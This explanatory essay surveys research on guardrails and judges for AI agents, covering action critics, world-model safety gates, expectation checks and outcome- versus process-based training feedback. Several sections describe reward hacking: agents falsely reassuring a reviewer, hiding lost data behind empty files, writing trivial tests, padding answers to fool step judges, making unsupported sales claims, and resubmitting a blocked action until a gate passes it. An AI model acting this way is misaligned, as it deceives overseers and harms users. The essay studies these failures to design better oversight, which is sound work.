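AEWM checks each action before the agent carries it out. If it classifies the action as noisy, it writes new reasoning and a new action, and the agent continues from those. Sun and colleagues compared this with letting the agent make three proposals at every step, or three attempts at the whole task, and having DeepSeek-V4-Pro choose the best. They averaged the scores over six benchmarks.

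| Agent | Alone | Best of three actions | Best of three attempts | With AEWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 28.5 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.5 | 38.9 | 38.9 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 42.2 | 45.4 | 45.6 | 48.8 |

Some of this improvement comes from the rewriting itself and would occur even if the judgements were worthless. A control experiment measured this by replacing AEWM's verdicts with random ones that triggered a rewrite equally often. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, the largest of the three agents scored 37.1 alone, 40.8 with random rewriting and 48.3 with AEWM choosing what to rewrite, so about two thirds of the gain came from the judgements. On BrowseComp, a test of web searching, the share was a little over half.

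Judging an action accurately also helps little unless the agent has a good alternative. When AEWM flagged actions but the agent had to come up with its own replacements, the agent's BrowseComp score fell from 40.9 to 36.2, below its score with no judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, working as both judge and editor, came within 0.7 points of AEWM on BrowseComp and within 2.6 on Terminal-Bench, although its judgments agreed much less with the labels. With a stronger agent, Qwen3.5-Plus, AEWM raised the BrowseComp score from 44.1 to 52.7 but produced only limited gains on terminal and software tasks.

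### Learning only from runs that ended well

A gate trained only on runs in which no data was lost would have the same weakness as a program that copies successful runs. It would estimate the risk of deleting as zero, and adjusting for the stakes could not help, because zero multiplied by any number is zero.

AEWM's reliance on successful runs isn't that bad, because those runs contain plenty of mistakes. *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025) describes a judge that reads the screen after each action to remove wrong steps from runs that are otherwise correct. But the mistakes in successful runs didn't stop the agent from succeeding, and an action that ruined its run never appears in AEWM's judging examples. The reason for this choice is practical, since an annotator can trace the path to a correct answer, while a failed run has no such path. *OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) calls it "notoriously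 difficult" to find the step responsible for a failure, and describes the final outcome as a highly unreliable label for individual steps.

The 3,000 test decisions also come from runs that succeeded or scored above 0.8, so AEWM's score on them can't show whether it would recognize a fatal mistake. The task results are better evidence, because the agents solved tasks with AEWM that they failed without it. Still, these benchmarks count every failure equally. A repeated search and a needlessly destructive command can both be "noisy", so a company that wanted to use AEWM as a gate would need a separate estimate of how much damage each action could do.

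The labels also depend on which agent was acting. Sun and colleagues note that each label describes what followed the action in one run, not the action's value across all possible futures. A weaker agent might fail to use a clue that DeepSeek-V4-Pro turned into an answer two steps later. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem here, since the smallest agent gained the most.

### Labels from demonstrations

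A judge can also learn without outcomes for the actions it rejects. *Look Before You Leap* (Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes GUI-Critic-R1, a judge trained to check the actions of agents that operate phones by tapping and typing. In one example, an agent that should rename an audio file is about to press "Delete", and the judge stops it.

In the training data, the correct examples are steps from recorded runs that succeeded. For the incorrect examples, a language model proposed its own actions at the same points, and the researchers kept those that failed a rule-based check. GPT-4o then reviewed both kinds, and the researchers discarded any label it disagreed with. Nobody carried out the rejected actions to see what would happen. People checked only the labels in the test set.

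A label of this kind measures roughly whether the action matches what a successful user did, so it doesn't depend on luck, but it can penalize a different approach that would also have worked. Wanyan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules sometimes do this, which is why they added the GPT-4o review. They also warn against asking a model to write reasoning for a label it has already seen. They had their models reason without the label and kept the reasoning that reached the right answer. This is a stricter safeguard than AEWM's instruction to ignore what happened next, although it too favors cases that a model can get right in advance.

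GUI-Critic-R1 judged 69.2% of test actions correctly when the instructions were new but the phone apps were familiar, compared with 66.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o did better when the apps were new (62.3% to 58.8%) and on websites (68.5% to 63.1%), so the training gave an advantage only in familiar apps. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, adding GUI-Critic-R1 raised an agent's success rate from 22.4% to 27.6%, or six more tasks. GPT-4o made no difference to the success rate when it judged actions beforehand, but raised it to 25.0% when it judged them afterwards. Wanyan and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's difficulty in predicting what an action will do, which is plausible but rests on a difference of only three tasks.

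Wu and colleagues later objected that GUI-Critic-R1 was trained only on phones, and that its test set comes from public data that other models may already have seen. They built a larger training set covering phones, websites and desktops by altering correct steps in fixed ways, for example by making the agent type before it has clicked on the text field. Their judge raised one agent's success on desktop tasks from 29.2% to 31.0%. *GAIA* (2026) argues that errors generated by simple rules don't resemble those of real agents, and that judges slow the agent down when they reason at length. Wanyan and colleagues' own results support the first point, since their judge's accuracy fell to about 50% when they replaced the model's mistakes with random actions in training. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) still relies on invented errors, of 12 kinds meant to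 mirror real ones.

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) compares a judge modelled on GUI-Critic-R1, which assesses an action before it is taken, with one that sees the screenshots from before and after the action. On 200 steps, the first agreed with human experts 88.7% of the time and the second about 90.5%. The comparison is rough, because the difference is too small to mean much with so few steps and the judges assessed different things. The first assessed whether an action was likely to make progress, and the second whether it had worked as expected.

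### Labelling the risk instead of the result

In *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators explored 193 live websites and labelled 4,939 actions by their possible consequences. "Safe" actions, such as following a link, have no lasting effect. "Low" risk actions, such as adding an item to a cart, have minor effects that the user can reverse. "High" risk actions, such as sending an email or deleting an account, have significant or irreversible effects.

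Under this scheme, deleting an account is high-risk whether or not anybody ever misses it. If the maintenance agent asked before every high-risk action, it would ask about all 1,000 folders and gain 8,000. It would gain 780 more with a classifier that takes the backup schedule into account and gives accurate probabilities, but would lose 10,500 with the classifier that is right 95% of the time.

The labels contain some hindsight, since annotators who couldn't tell what a button would do could press it and revise the label. This is a legitimate use of an outcome, because a button usually does the same thing every time, so one press is good evidence of what the next will do. But finding that one folder has no backup is much weaker evidence about whether other folders have one.

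Training on these labels raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads screenshots, from 37% to 80%, and the share of high-risk actions it caught from 20% to 76%. It caught 90% on new websites of a kind it had trained on, but 67% on social and entertainment sites, which the training data excluded. Users can choose whether the agent pauses only for high-risk actions or for low-risk ones too.

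Zheng and colleagues say that this isn't reliable enough where the stakes are high, and the folder example supports their view. Suppose 50 of 1,000 deletions are harmful, and a gate catches 76% of those with no false alarms. The agent gains 9,500 from the harmless deletions and 304 from asking about the 38 folders that the gate catches, but loses 4,800 on the 12 that it misses. The total is 5,004, well below the 8,000 from always asking. Even with no false alarms, the gate would have to catch about 91% of the harmful deletions to do better than always asking.

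Many of the remaining mistakes in *WebGuard* came from misjudging what an action would do. The models rated filling in a field on a passport application as high-risk, although nothing happens until the user submits the form. They also treated a "Checkout" button as a purchase when it only opened the next page. Zheng and colleagues suggest that better guards may need world models that simulate how a website will respond.

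## Predicting the consequences before the action is carried out

A world model predicts what will follow from an action in a given situation. If a guard mistakes pressing a "Checkout" button for making a purchase, a world model could correct the mistake before anyone presses the button. For language agents, *MLE-World* (2026) defines a world model as a model that predicts the resulting observation without executing the action. A judge can then assess the predicted observation instead of the real one. The Agent-Editing World Model skips this step and predicts the action's usefulness directly.

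Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, distinguish two ways of using such a prediction. In both, a world model W takes the history, the proposed action and the safety rules, and returns the predicted consequences r:

r = W(h, a, rules)

If the prediction is only advice, the agent reads it and keeps or changes its action as it likes:

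a' = π(h, a, r)

Here π is the agent's way of choosing, and a' is the action it settles on. If the prediction controls a gate, a rule G turns it into a decision b, which either allows the action or sends it back:

b = G(r)

An agent whose action comes back has to propose another, and the world model assesses that one too.

### Predictions in words

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes a computer's main version of Python to get one project running. This solves the immediate problem but breaks system services that relied on the old version. The paper's guardrail, SafePred, is meant to catch such delayed harm. It prompts a language model to predict how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example whether it will create an obstacle that the agent can't undo. The model then lists the safety rules that these consequences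 would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation and revises its plan. SafePred doesn't simulate the following steps one by one, because Chen and colleagues consider long simulations unreliable.

They tested it with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks with safety risks, the agent followed the safety rules in 99% of tasks, up from 87% without a guardrail, and completed 35% of tasks, up from 22%. On WASP, where web pages contain malicious instructions, it followed the rules in 97.6% of tasks, up from 54.8%. With HarmonyGuard, a guardrail that judges only the current state and action, the agent followed the rules in 93.0% of tasks on OS-Harm and 92.9% on WASP.

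The evidence about delayed harm is thinner. Chen and colleagues classified 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risks. The agent followed the rules in 41 of these without a guardrail, and in all 44 with either SafePred or a general safety prompt, though with the prompt it completed only one task. Chen and colleagues report a 35% completion rate with SafePred on these tasks, but their figures for the other tasks and for the whole set imply 25%, or 11 tasks, compared with 10 without a guardrail. So most of the improvement came from tasks with immediate risks. They acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed harms.

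SafePred's results may also come more from its guidance than from better detection. When the guardrails labeled recorded WASP steps as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. On OS-Harm, SafePred nearly doubled the number of tokens per task and nearly tripled the average delay.

### Predictions in numbers

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by not predicting any text. A language model converts the observations and actions into lists of numbers, and a small neural network maintains a fixed-size summary of the run. Given a proposed action, the network predicts the next summary. One small predictor uses this prediction to estimate the risk that the action itself does harm, and another estimates whether risk is building up over several steps. For example, an agent might leak an internal file by finding it, moving it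 to a shared workspace and then creating a public link to it, even though each step looks routine.

DreamGuard blocks an action if the immediate risk exceeds one threshold, holds it if a combined score exceeds another, and otherwise lets it pass. A check takes 25 milliseconds on average, compared with between 7 and 19 seconds for SafePred in the same tests.

On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk accumulates over several steps, DreamGuard intervened in 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones. SafePred did worse than chance, intervening in 37.0% of unsafe runs and 44.4% of safe ones. However, Chen and colleagues designed SafePred for agents that operate a screen, and DreamGuard had the advantage of training on other SafetyDrift runs. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool use, DreamGuard intervened in 76.9% of unsafe runs and 29.4% of safe ones.

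That false alarm rate shows a limit of how Lin and colleagues set the thresholds. They record the highest score in each of a set of safe runs and choose a threshold that only a small share of those runs would reach. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5%, the threshold would be the 95th-lowest score. This controls false alarms on runs of the same kind, but AgentDojo runs are different. The method also doesn't account for the stakes. The maintenance agent should ask whenever the risk of a missing backup is above about 0.5%, however many harmless deletions that interrupts.

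Lin and colleagues also tested a version that scored the current summary instead of the predicted one. On a benchmark of security risks, prediction mainly reduced false alarms. The version without it caught almost as many unsafe runs (76.1%, compared with 77.2% with prediction) but interrupted 25.4% of safe runs, compared with 9.8%.

### No new evidence about the case

SafePred and DreamGuard both compute their predictions from the history and the proposed action, so the predictions can't give a judge any information about the case that wasn't already there.

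Suppose the server's real reply includes "no snapshot found" whenever a folder has no backup. A world model that knows only the 95% rate generates one possible reply. It will include the warning 5% of the time, whether or not this particular folder has a backup. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a backup after a generated warning is

(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05) = 0.95

A real warning would have lowered it to zero. A gate that blocked deletions only after a generated warning would block about 50 deletions in 1,000, chosen at random. The 950 remaining deletions would have a total expected value of -9,975, and asking about the other 50 folders would add 400. The total would be -9,575, compared with 8,000 for always asking.

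In general, the history and the action screen off the prediction:

P(outcome | h, a, r) = P(outcome | h, a)

Prediction can still help, because judges rarely use all the information they have. In the earlier example of 1,000 folders, 800 were on the backup schedule and 200 were not. A judge who has the schedule but overlooks it will estimate the risk at 5% for every folder. If writing out the consequences leads the judge to notice that a folder is not on the schedule, the estimate for that folder rises to 24%. The agent can then gain 8,780 points by deleting the scheduled folders and asking about the rest. If the schedule is the only relevant information in the history, the agent cannot gain more than that on average by using any world model. Looking up every backup gains 8,900 points, after subtracting 1 point per lookup.

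A world model also contributes general knowledge from its training, such as how often backup jobs fail without anyone noticing. This knowledge comes from other cases, so it depends on which cases are in the training data. *MLE-World*, whose model predicts the output of machine-learning programs, keeps failed runs in its data. A model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on programs with bugs, where a prediction is most useful.

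A trial on a copy of the system adds evidence about the case, as long as the copy includes the backup system. Predictions can help a company decide which trials are worth running. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a language model predicts the results of proposed research experiments. Adding the real results of a few top-rated proposals to the model's records improves its other predictions. A company could similarly try only the riskiest-looking commands on a copy. It couldn't test an email to a customer this way, because the copy doesn't include the customer.

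### Advice and gates compared

Zhao and colleagues tested whether predictions make agents safer. They ran four models without predictions, with predictions as optional advice, and with predictions used as a gate. By default, the same model both acted and predicted the consequences. In HarnessAudit, a set of digital workflows with rules about tools and information, they gave each agent two scores out of 100, one for following the safety rules and one for completing the task.

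| Agent | Safety, no prediction | Safety, advice | Safety, gate | Completion, no prediction | Completion, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The gate raised safety for all four agents, although three of them completed less of their tasks. Advice lowered safety for Qwen and GLM and raised it for the other two. Some of these changes are too small to mean much, because scores vary between runs. When the researchers also tested Qwen with two other models as predictors, its three baseline scores, without predictions, ranged from 76.8 to 78.8. But advice lowered Qwen's safety score with all three predictors, by 3.4, 5.9 and 4.8 points, so it does seem to make Qwen less safe.

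The agents asked for advice in only 25% to 47% of the workflow runs. After receiving it, they changed their next action about nine times in ten, but their recorded rate of correcting unsafe actions was between 0 and 20%. Some agents treated a favorable prediction as permission. In one run, an agent preparing a compliance report asked about the exact filing it had drafted. The predictor found no violations and gave it a risk score of 0, and the agent filed the report. The evaluator then recorded a breach of an access rule.

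The household results are mixed. IS-Bench measured how often agents doing chores in a simulated home completed the task and passed the safety checks.

| Agent | No prediction | Advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

GPT-5.6-Terra did 5.5 points worse when advice was available, but it never asked for any in these tasks, so the content of the advice can't have caused the drop. Either the drop was chance or the presence of the tool distracted the agent. This makes it hard to draw conclusions from the smaller differences in the table, though Gemini's gain of 12.6 points with the gate is harder to dismiss.

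On the workflows, the gate used about 850,000 tokens per task, 6.31 times as many as the 135,000 used without prediction. In the household, it used 3.15 times as many. Whether that is too much depends on the stakes. It would be wasteful for harmless chores, but probably justified when a mistake could lose a company's database.

### Proposing until something passes

In one household run, an agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. The strip was still on, so the danger hadn't changed, but this time the predictor gave the action a risk of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, on the grounds that careful pouring could manage the hazard. The gate let the action pass, and the run failed its safety check.

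This is a general weakness of gates that assess one proposal after another. Suppose a world model overlooks the danger in a harmful command 20% of the time, and its errors on different versions of the command are independent. An agent that submits five versions will get at least one past the gate with probability

1 - 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

In practice, the model's errors will be correlated, which makes the problem smaller, but an agent that keeps revising its proposal until one passes still tends to end up with the action whose risk the model underestimates most. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that optimization can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. After a refusal, a gate could require the agent to show what has changed before it proposes the same action again.

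### How far ahead the models can see

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models' predictions on recorded runs. Each model saw the history and the proposed action and had to say whether a particular action in the run was risky. That action could be any of the next six in the workflows, counting the proposed one, and any of the next three in the household.

Several models caught a much smaller share of the risky actions after the first action, even where their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Most actions are safe, so a model can miss many dangerous ones and still have high overall accuracy, like the classifier that called every folder deletion harmless. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model designed to simulate agents' environments, held up comparatively well when it judged a later action directly.

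Simulating the steps in between didn't reliably help. When Qwen3.5-27B had the full safety rules and looked six actions ahead, step-by-step simulation was more accurate overall than direct judgement but caught fewer of the risky actions. This somewhat supports Chen and colleagues' decision to avoid long simulations.

Zhao and colleagues' test is harder than a gate's usual job. To predict whether an agent's fourth action will be risky, a model has to guess what the agent will do as well as what will happen, whereas a gate can check the fourth action when the agent proposes it. Long-range prediction is essential only when an early action makes later harm hard to avoid. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that clears logs, making a future audit impossible. The labels in Zhao and colleagues' test mark which actions were risky, not which earlier actions made them so. Poor results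 are therefore a reason for caution, but they don't directly measure how well a model recognizes an action like clearing the logs.

### Tampering with the prediction

If the gate's benefit comes from good predictions, corrupting the predictions should remove that benefit. Zhao and colleagues corrupted them in five ways, four of which were removing the explanation, damaging its key words, replacing it with irrelevant text, and replacing it with filler. With irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM's safety score also rose and its completion score fell, while both of Gemini's scores fell.

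Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can persist even when agents don't use the prediction's content faithfully. This is true of the explanation, but all four versions kept the judgement of whether the action was risky, which is the part a gate needs in order to block the action. The lower completion scores also suggest that the agents had been using the explanations to find a safe way to finish the task.

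In the fifth version, the researchers reversed the risk judgement as well, so that the gate tended to block actions the model rated safe and allow those it rated dangerous. The table compares the results with those from ordinary predictions and from sandbox trials, in which the researchers ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment before the gate allowed or blocked it.

| Feedback | Qwen: safety / completion | GLM: safety / completion | Gemini: safety / completion |
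|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Ordinary prediction | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox trial | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

Reversing the predictions produced the highest safety scores, because agents that get almost nothing done break few rules. A safety score is therefore of little use in judging a gate without a report of how much the agent accomplished.

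The sandbox made little difference to safety for Qwen and GLM, but it raised Gemini's score by about 10 points over ordinary predictions without lowering completion. A trial adds evidence that a prediction doesn't, but it shows only what one action does, and the researchers could assess the result only with the safety checks available to them. If no check covers an access rule, running the action on a copy won't reveal that it breaks the rule. An action can also pass its trial and contribute to harm several steps later. Zhao and colleagues rightly stress that violations remained after these locally correct assessments. Still, Gemini's result suggests that better evidence can help.

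### Stating an expectation and checking it afterwards

An agent can also write down what it expects before it acts and compare this with what happens. Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *As Expected?*, use this method to save computation. Their agent plans up to five actions at once and writes an expectation e for those whose results it can predict, on average fewer than half of them. After each such action, a verifier compares the expectation with the next observation:

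v = V(o', e)

If the score v is above a threshold, the agent carries on. Otherwise, it discards the rest of the batch and makes a new plan from the latest observation. The agent writes e before the action, but the verifier needs o', so the method combines a prediction with a hindsight judgement.

In one example, an agent tries to put a glass cup in an oven, but the oven is closed. An agent working through a fixed batch of actions turns on the empty oven, waits and inspects it. An agent that wrote down beforehand that the cup would move to the oven notices the mismatch and stops. In ALFWorld, agents with this check scored 88.6 on average, compared with 88.8 for agents that planned one action at a time and 83.6 for agents that worked through batches without checking. Across three benchmarks, the method used 29% to 35% fewer tokens than planning one action at a time, with tokens weighted by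 price.

The verifier was very reliable with text but less so with images. In a sample from a simulated home, it correctly judged 87% of the actions that failed and left everything unchanged. When an action succeeded and changed something, the verifier had to decide whether the change was the expected one, and it was right only 65% of the time.

The check can also pass when the plan is bad, as Zhu and colleagues point out. A robot's actions may have exactly the predicted results without bringing it closer to its goal. *Rethink Before You Execute* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far the next few planned actions would advance the task and makes a new plan if progress would be too slow. This raised the success rate on difficult tasks with real robots by 13.3 percentage points.

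The check comes too late to save the first folder the maintenance agent deletes. If the agent expects "deleted" and the server returns "deleted", the check passes whether or not the company has just lost its data. If the server returns "deleted; no snapshot found", a good verifier will detect the difference, but Zhu and colleagues' verifier for text might not, because it measures overall similarity in meaning and the two replies may be similar enough to pass.

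The check can still protect the next folder. Suppose the agent plans to delete five folders that are not on the backup schedule, each with a 24% chance of having no backup, and the server reports any missing snapshot. Without checks, the company loses the data in 1.2 folders on average. If the agent stops at the first warning, it loses at most one, and the average falls to

1 - 0.76^5 ≈ 0.75

To save that one too, the agent has to look for the backup before deleting anything. Zhu and colleagues' agent writes no expectations for actions that gather information, since it can't predict what it will find. After such an action, it discards any planned actions that would change something, because it chose them without the new information. An agent that planned to list the backups and then delete the folder would have to read the list and decide again whether to delete it.

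## Whether feedback for training should wait for the outcome

So far, the maintenance agent has done nothing to influence its judge. That changes when developers train the agent on the judge's scores. Training makes high-scoring actions more common, whether they scored well because they were good or because they changed the evidence the judge relies on.

Suppose the folder's owner scores each deletion immediately, by what she expects it to be worth. If the agent reports that it hasn't looked for a backup, she scores the deletion -10.5. If it reports that there is definitely a backup, and she becomes 99.9% sure there is one, she scores it 9.59. The company is no better off, but training on her scores will teach the agent to make the second report.

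If the owner waits to see whether anyone misses the data, the agent gains nothing by reassuring her. But it might learn to keep losses out of the record, for instance by leaving empty files with the old names. Let n be the share of losses that reach the record, and suppose the rest look like harmless deletions. Deleting then scores on average

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × [10(1 - n) - 400n] = 10 - 20.5n

Asking scores 8, so the agent will learn to delete if fewer than about one loss in ten reaches the record.

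Both are examples of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers wouldn't want. In January 2025, one research group proposed to remedy this by having judges wait for the outcome, while another proposed having them judge without considering outcomes. An older comparison, in mathematics, had shown some drawbacks of each approach.

### Right answers from wrong steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on school arithmetic problems. Feedback depends only on the final answer in outcome supervision, while in process supervision people demonstrate or check each step. The table shows how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step. A reward model is a model that the researchers train to score solutions,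 here to select the best of 96 attempts.

| Training | Selection of the answer | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
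| Human solutions | Reward model trained on checked steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers alone produced nearly as many right answers, but more of them came from faulty reasoning. The figures for wrong steps are noisy. One of them, 12.4%, would be 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 22.8% if one rater was enough.

Surprisingly, the reward models trained on final-answer labels agreed more closely with people's labels for the steps than with those final-answer labels. Perhaps recognizing correct steps is the easiest way to predict whether an answer is correct in school arithmetic. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to this dataset.

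The people who checked the steps could see the reference solution and the model's complete attempt, so they judged the steps after the outcome was available. Process supervision differs from outcome supervision in what the judge evaluates, and a judge of the process may still know the outcome.

Hunter Lightman and colleagues continued this work in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which *ToolComp* (2025) credits with demonstrating the power of process supervision in mathematics. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later found that training a judge only on whether final answers are right can also teach it to find faulty steps, but not reliably. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved at judging answers and steps together, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at judging answers but later got worse at judging steps.

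Models can also exploit automated process judges. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), training on one such judge led to empty or nonsensical answers that still scored highly, and training on another led to answers with a single step. In *ScalePRM* (2025), some models appended unrelated problems that were already solved. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward, the number of steps kept growing during training. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learning to write critiques raised its process reward by repeating the same critique, while its outcome reward fell.

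A learned judge of a model's steps is only as reliable as its resistance to tricks such as padding and repetition. In arithmetic problems, the final answer is a useful check on these tricks because the model can't change the answer key.

### Rewarding false hopes

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and the chatbot learns to produce the kind they prefer. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who give feedback right after a conversation are partly rating their own predictions of the outcome, and that a chatbot can raise its ratings by making those predictions too optimistic.

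Let z be a customer's state of mind after the conversation and s the true state of the world, such as what the products can do. Let U(s, z) be how well things will go for the customer, on average, if the world is s and the customer acts on z. Liang and colleagues define two values, which can be written as

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s, z)

Both sums run over the possible states of the world. In the foresight value, b(s | z) is the customer's belief about the world after talking to the chatbot. In the hindsight value, P(s) comes from a world model that isn't given the conversation, so the chatbot's words affect this value only through what the customer does.

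Suppose a customer using a shopping chatbot needs an 8K television, and the listing for one set doesn't give its resolution. Of the sets with such listings, 30% are 8K. Buying a suitable set is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth -1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know the resolution, the customer buys nothing, so the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it says the set is 8K, the customer becomes 90% sure and buys it. The foresight value, which uses the customer's belief, is then 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8. The hindsight value, which uses the actual frequency, is 0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4. Training on the foresight value therefore rewards the unsupported claim, while training on the hindsight value punishes it.

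Waiting for real purchases would be slow and would expose people to harm, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. In their main setting, an online shop, the chatbot knew the price and eight features of each of three products, and the customer could learn about the hidden ones only by asking. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two stores, chose a product or nothing, and said which store had served it better only after learning whether the product met its requirement. For comparison, the researchers also trained chatbots on preferences that the simulated customer gave before learning the result.

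When trained on immediate feedback, Llama-2-7B, a small model, received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from -1 to 1, but customers' actual utility averaged -0.71. With simulated hindsight, the rating fell to 0.41 and utility rose to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, so the benefit didn't depend on a much better simulator. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and course advice.

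They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement and read the chatbot's prepared answers to their questions. Those who bought an item rated the service again after learning whether the item met their requirement, and they could return it.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
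| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the result, people were about equally happy with both chatbots, so a developer could not have told from those ratings that one was misleading its customers. The participants weren't spending their own money, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference in the later ratings.

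Other research supports the claim that immediate ratings depend on beliefs that may be wrong. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that such ratings can mislead when the consequences come later. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which of its actions they preferred. For example, a person may approve of a fast but dangerous route because they mistakenly believe the robot can handle it.

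### What a simulated outcome can miss

One chatbot trained with simulated hindsight still misled a customer in a way that the outcome would not reveal. The customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the first. The customer bought it, and it met the requirement. By Liang and colleagues' measure, the purchase had a utility of 770/950, or 0.81, instead of 1, but the customer would never find out about the cheaper one. To catch the omission, evaluators would have to see the other products as well. Liang and colleagues also tested this version, which they call oracle hindsight.

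The simulation may also be wrong, and the chatbot can benefit from errors that are already there. Liang and colleagues correctly point out that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the world model's predictions, since it can't influence the model's errors. But if the world model predicts that 60% of the unlabelled televisions are 8K, falsely claiming that one of them is 8K has a hindsight value of 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2, compared with 0 for honesty.

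*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines this problem. A world model is exploitable if it ranks one way of behaving above another when the second does better in the real environment. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when an agent has a large set of possible behaviors. It also derives a "safe horizon" for a weaker definition of exploitation, which is how far ahead the agent can plan and still avoid the problem.

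It is also unclear how long to wait. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward - lowest reward) / (1 - γ)

where γ is the weight that each step's reward has relative to the step before. If rewards count 10% less with each month of delay, a judge who waits a year could still miss about a quarter of the largest possible difference. The bound shrinks as the judge waits longer, but nobody wants to wait four years to train a server agent.

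### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, worry about agents that spread a reward hack over several steps. An early step can set up a reward that the agent collects later, and an overseer may not understand the connection. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses the action that maximizes

reward now + expected later rewards

so a good result later makes the preparatory step more likely. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the second term:

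reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, and it must not depend on what the action led to. The researchers record a complete run, divide it into one-step runs, add the approval to each step's reward and then train as usual. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer thinks each step is a good idea.

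In their coding experiment, the agent first wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much they covered. The program's score was mainly the share of those tests that it passed. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write one trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The agent trained with MONA sorted the list. It earned less of the reward the researchers measured, but did better on tests it hadn't written.

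The reward for tests had a weight of 0.1. Suppose an agent can write ten trivial tests, all of which its program would pass, or ten varied tests, of which it would pass 70%. If all the tests are correct, ordinary training gives a total reward of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for writing the trivial tests and 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 for writing the varied ones. MONA gives 0.1 for either, which removes the incentive to write trivial tests but adds none to write varied ones. The MONA agent wrote varied tests anyway, but a better overseer would have rewarded it for doing so.

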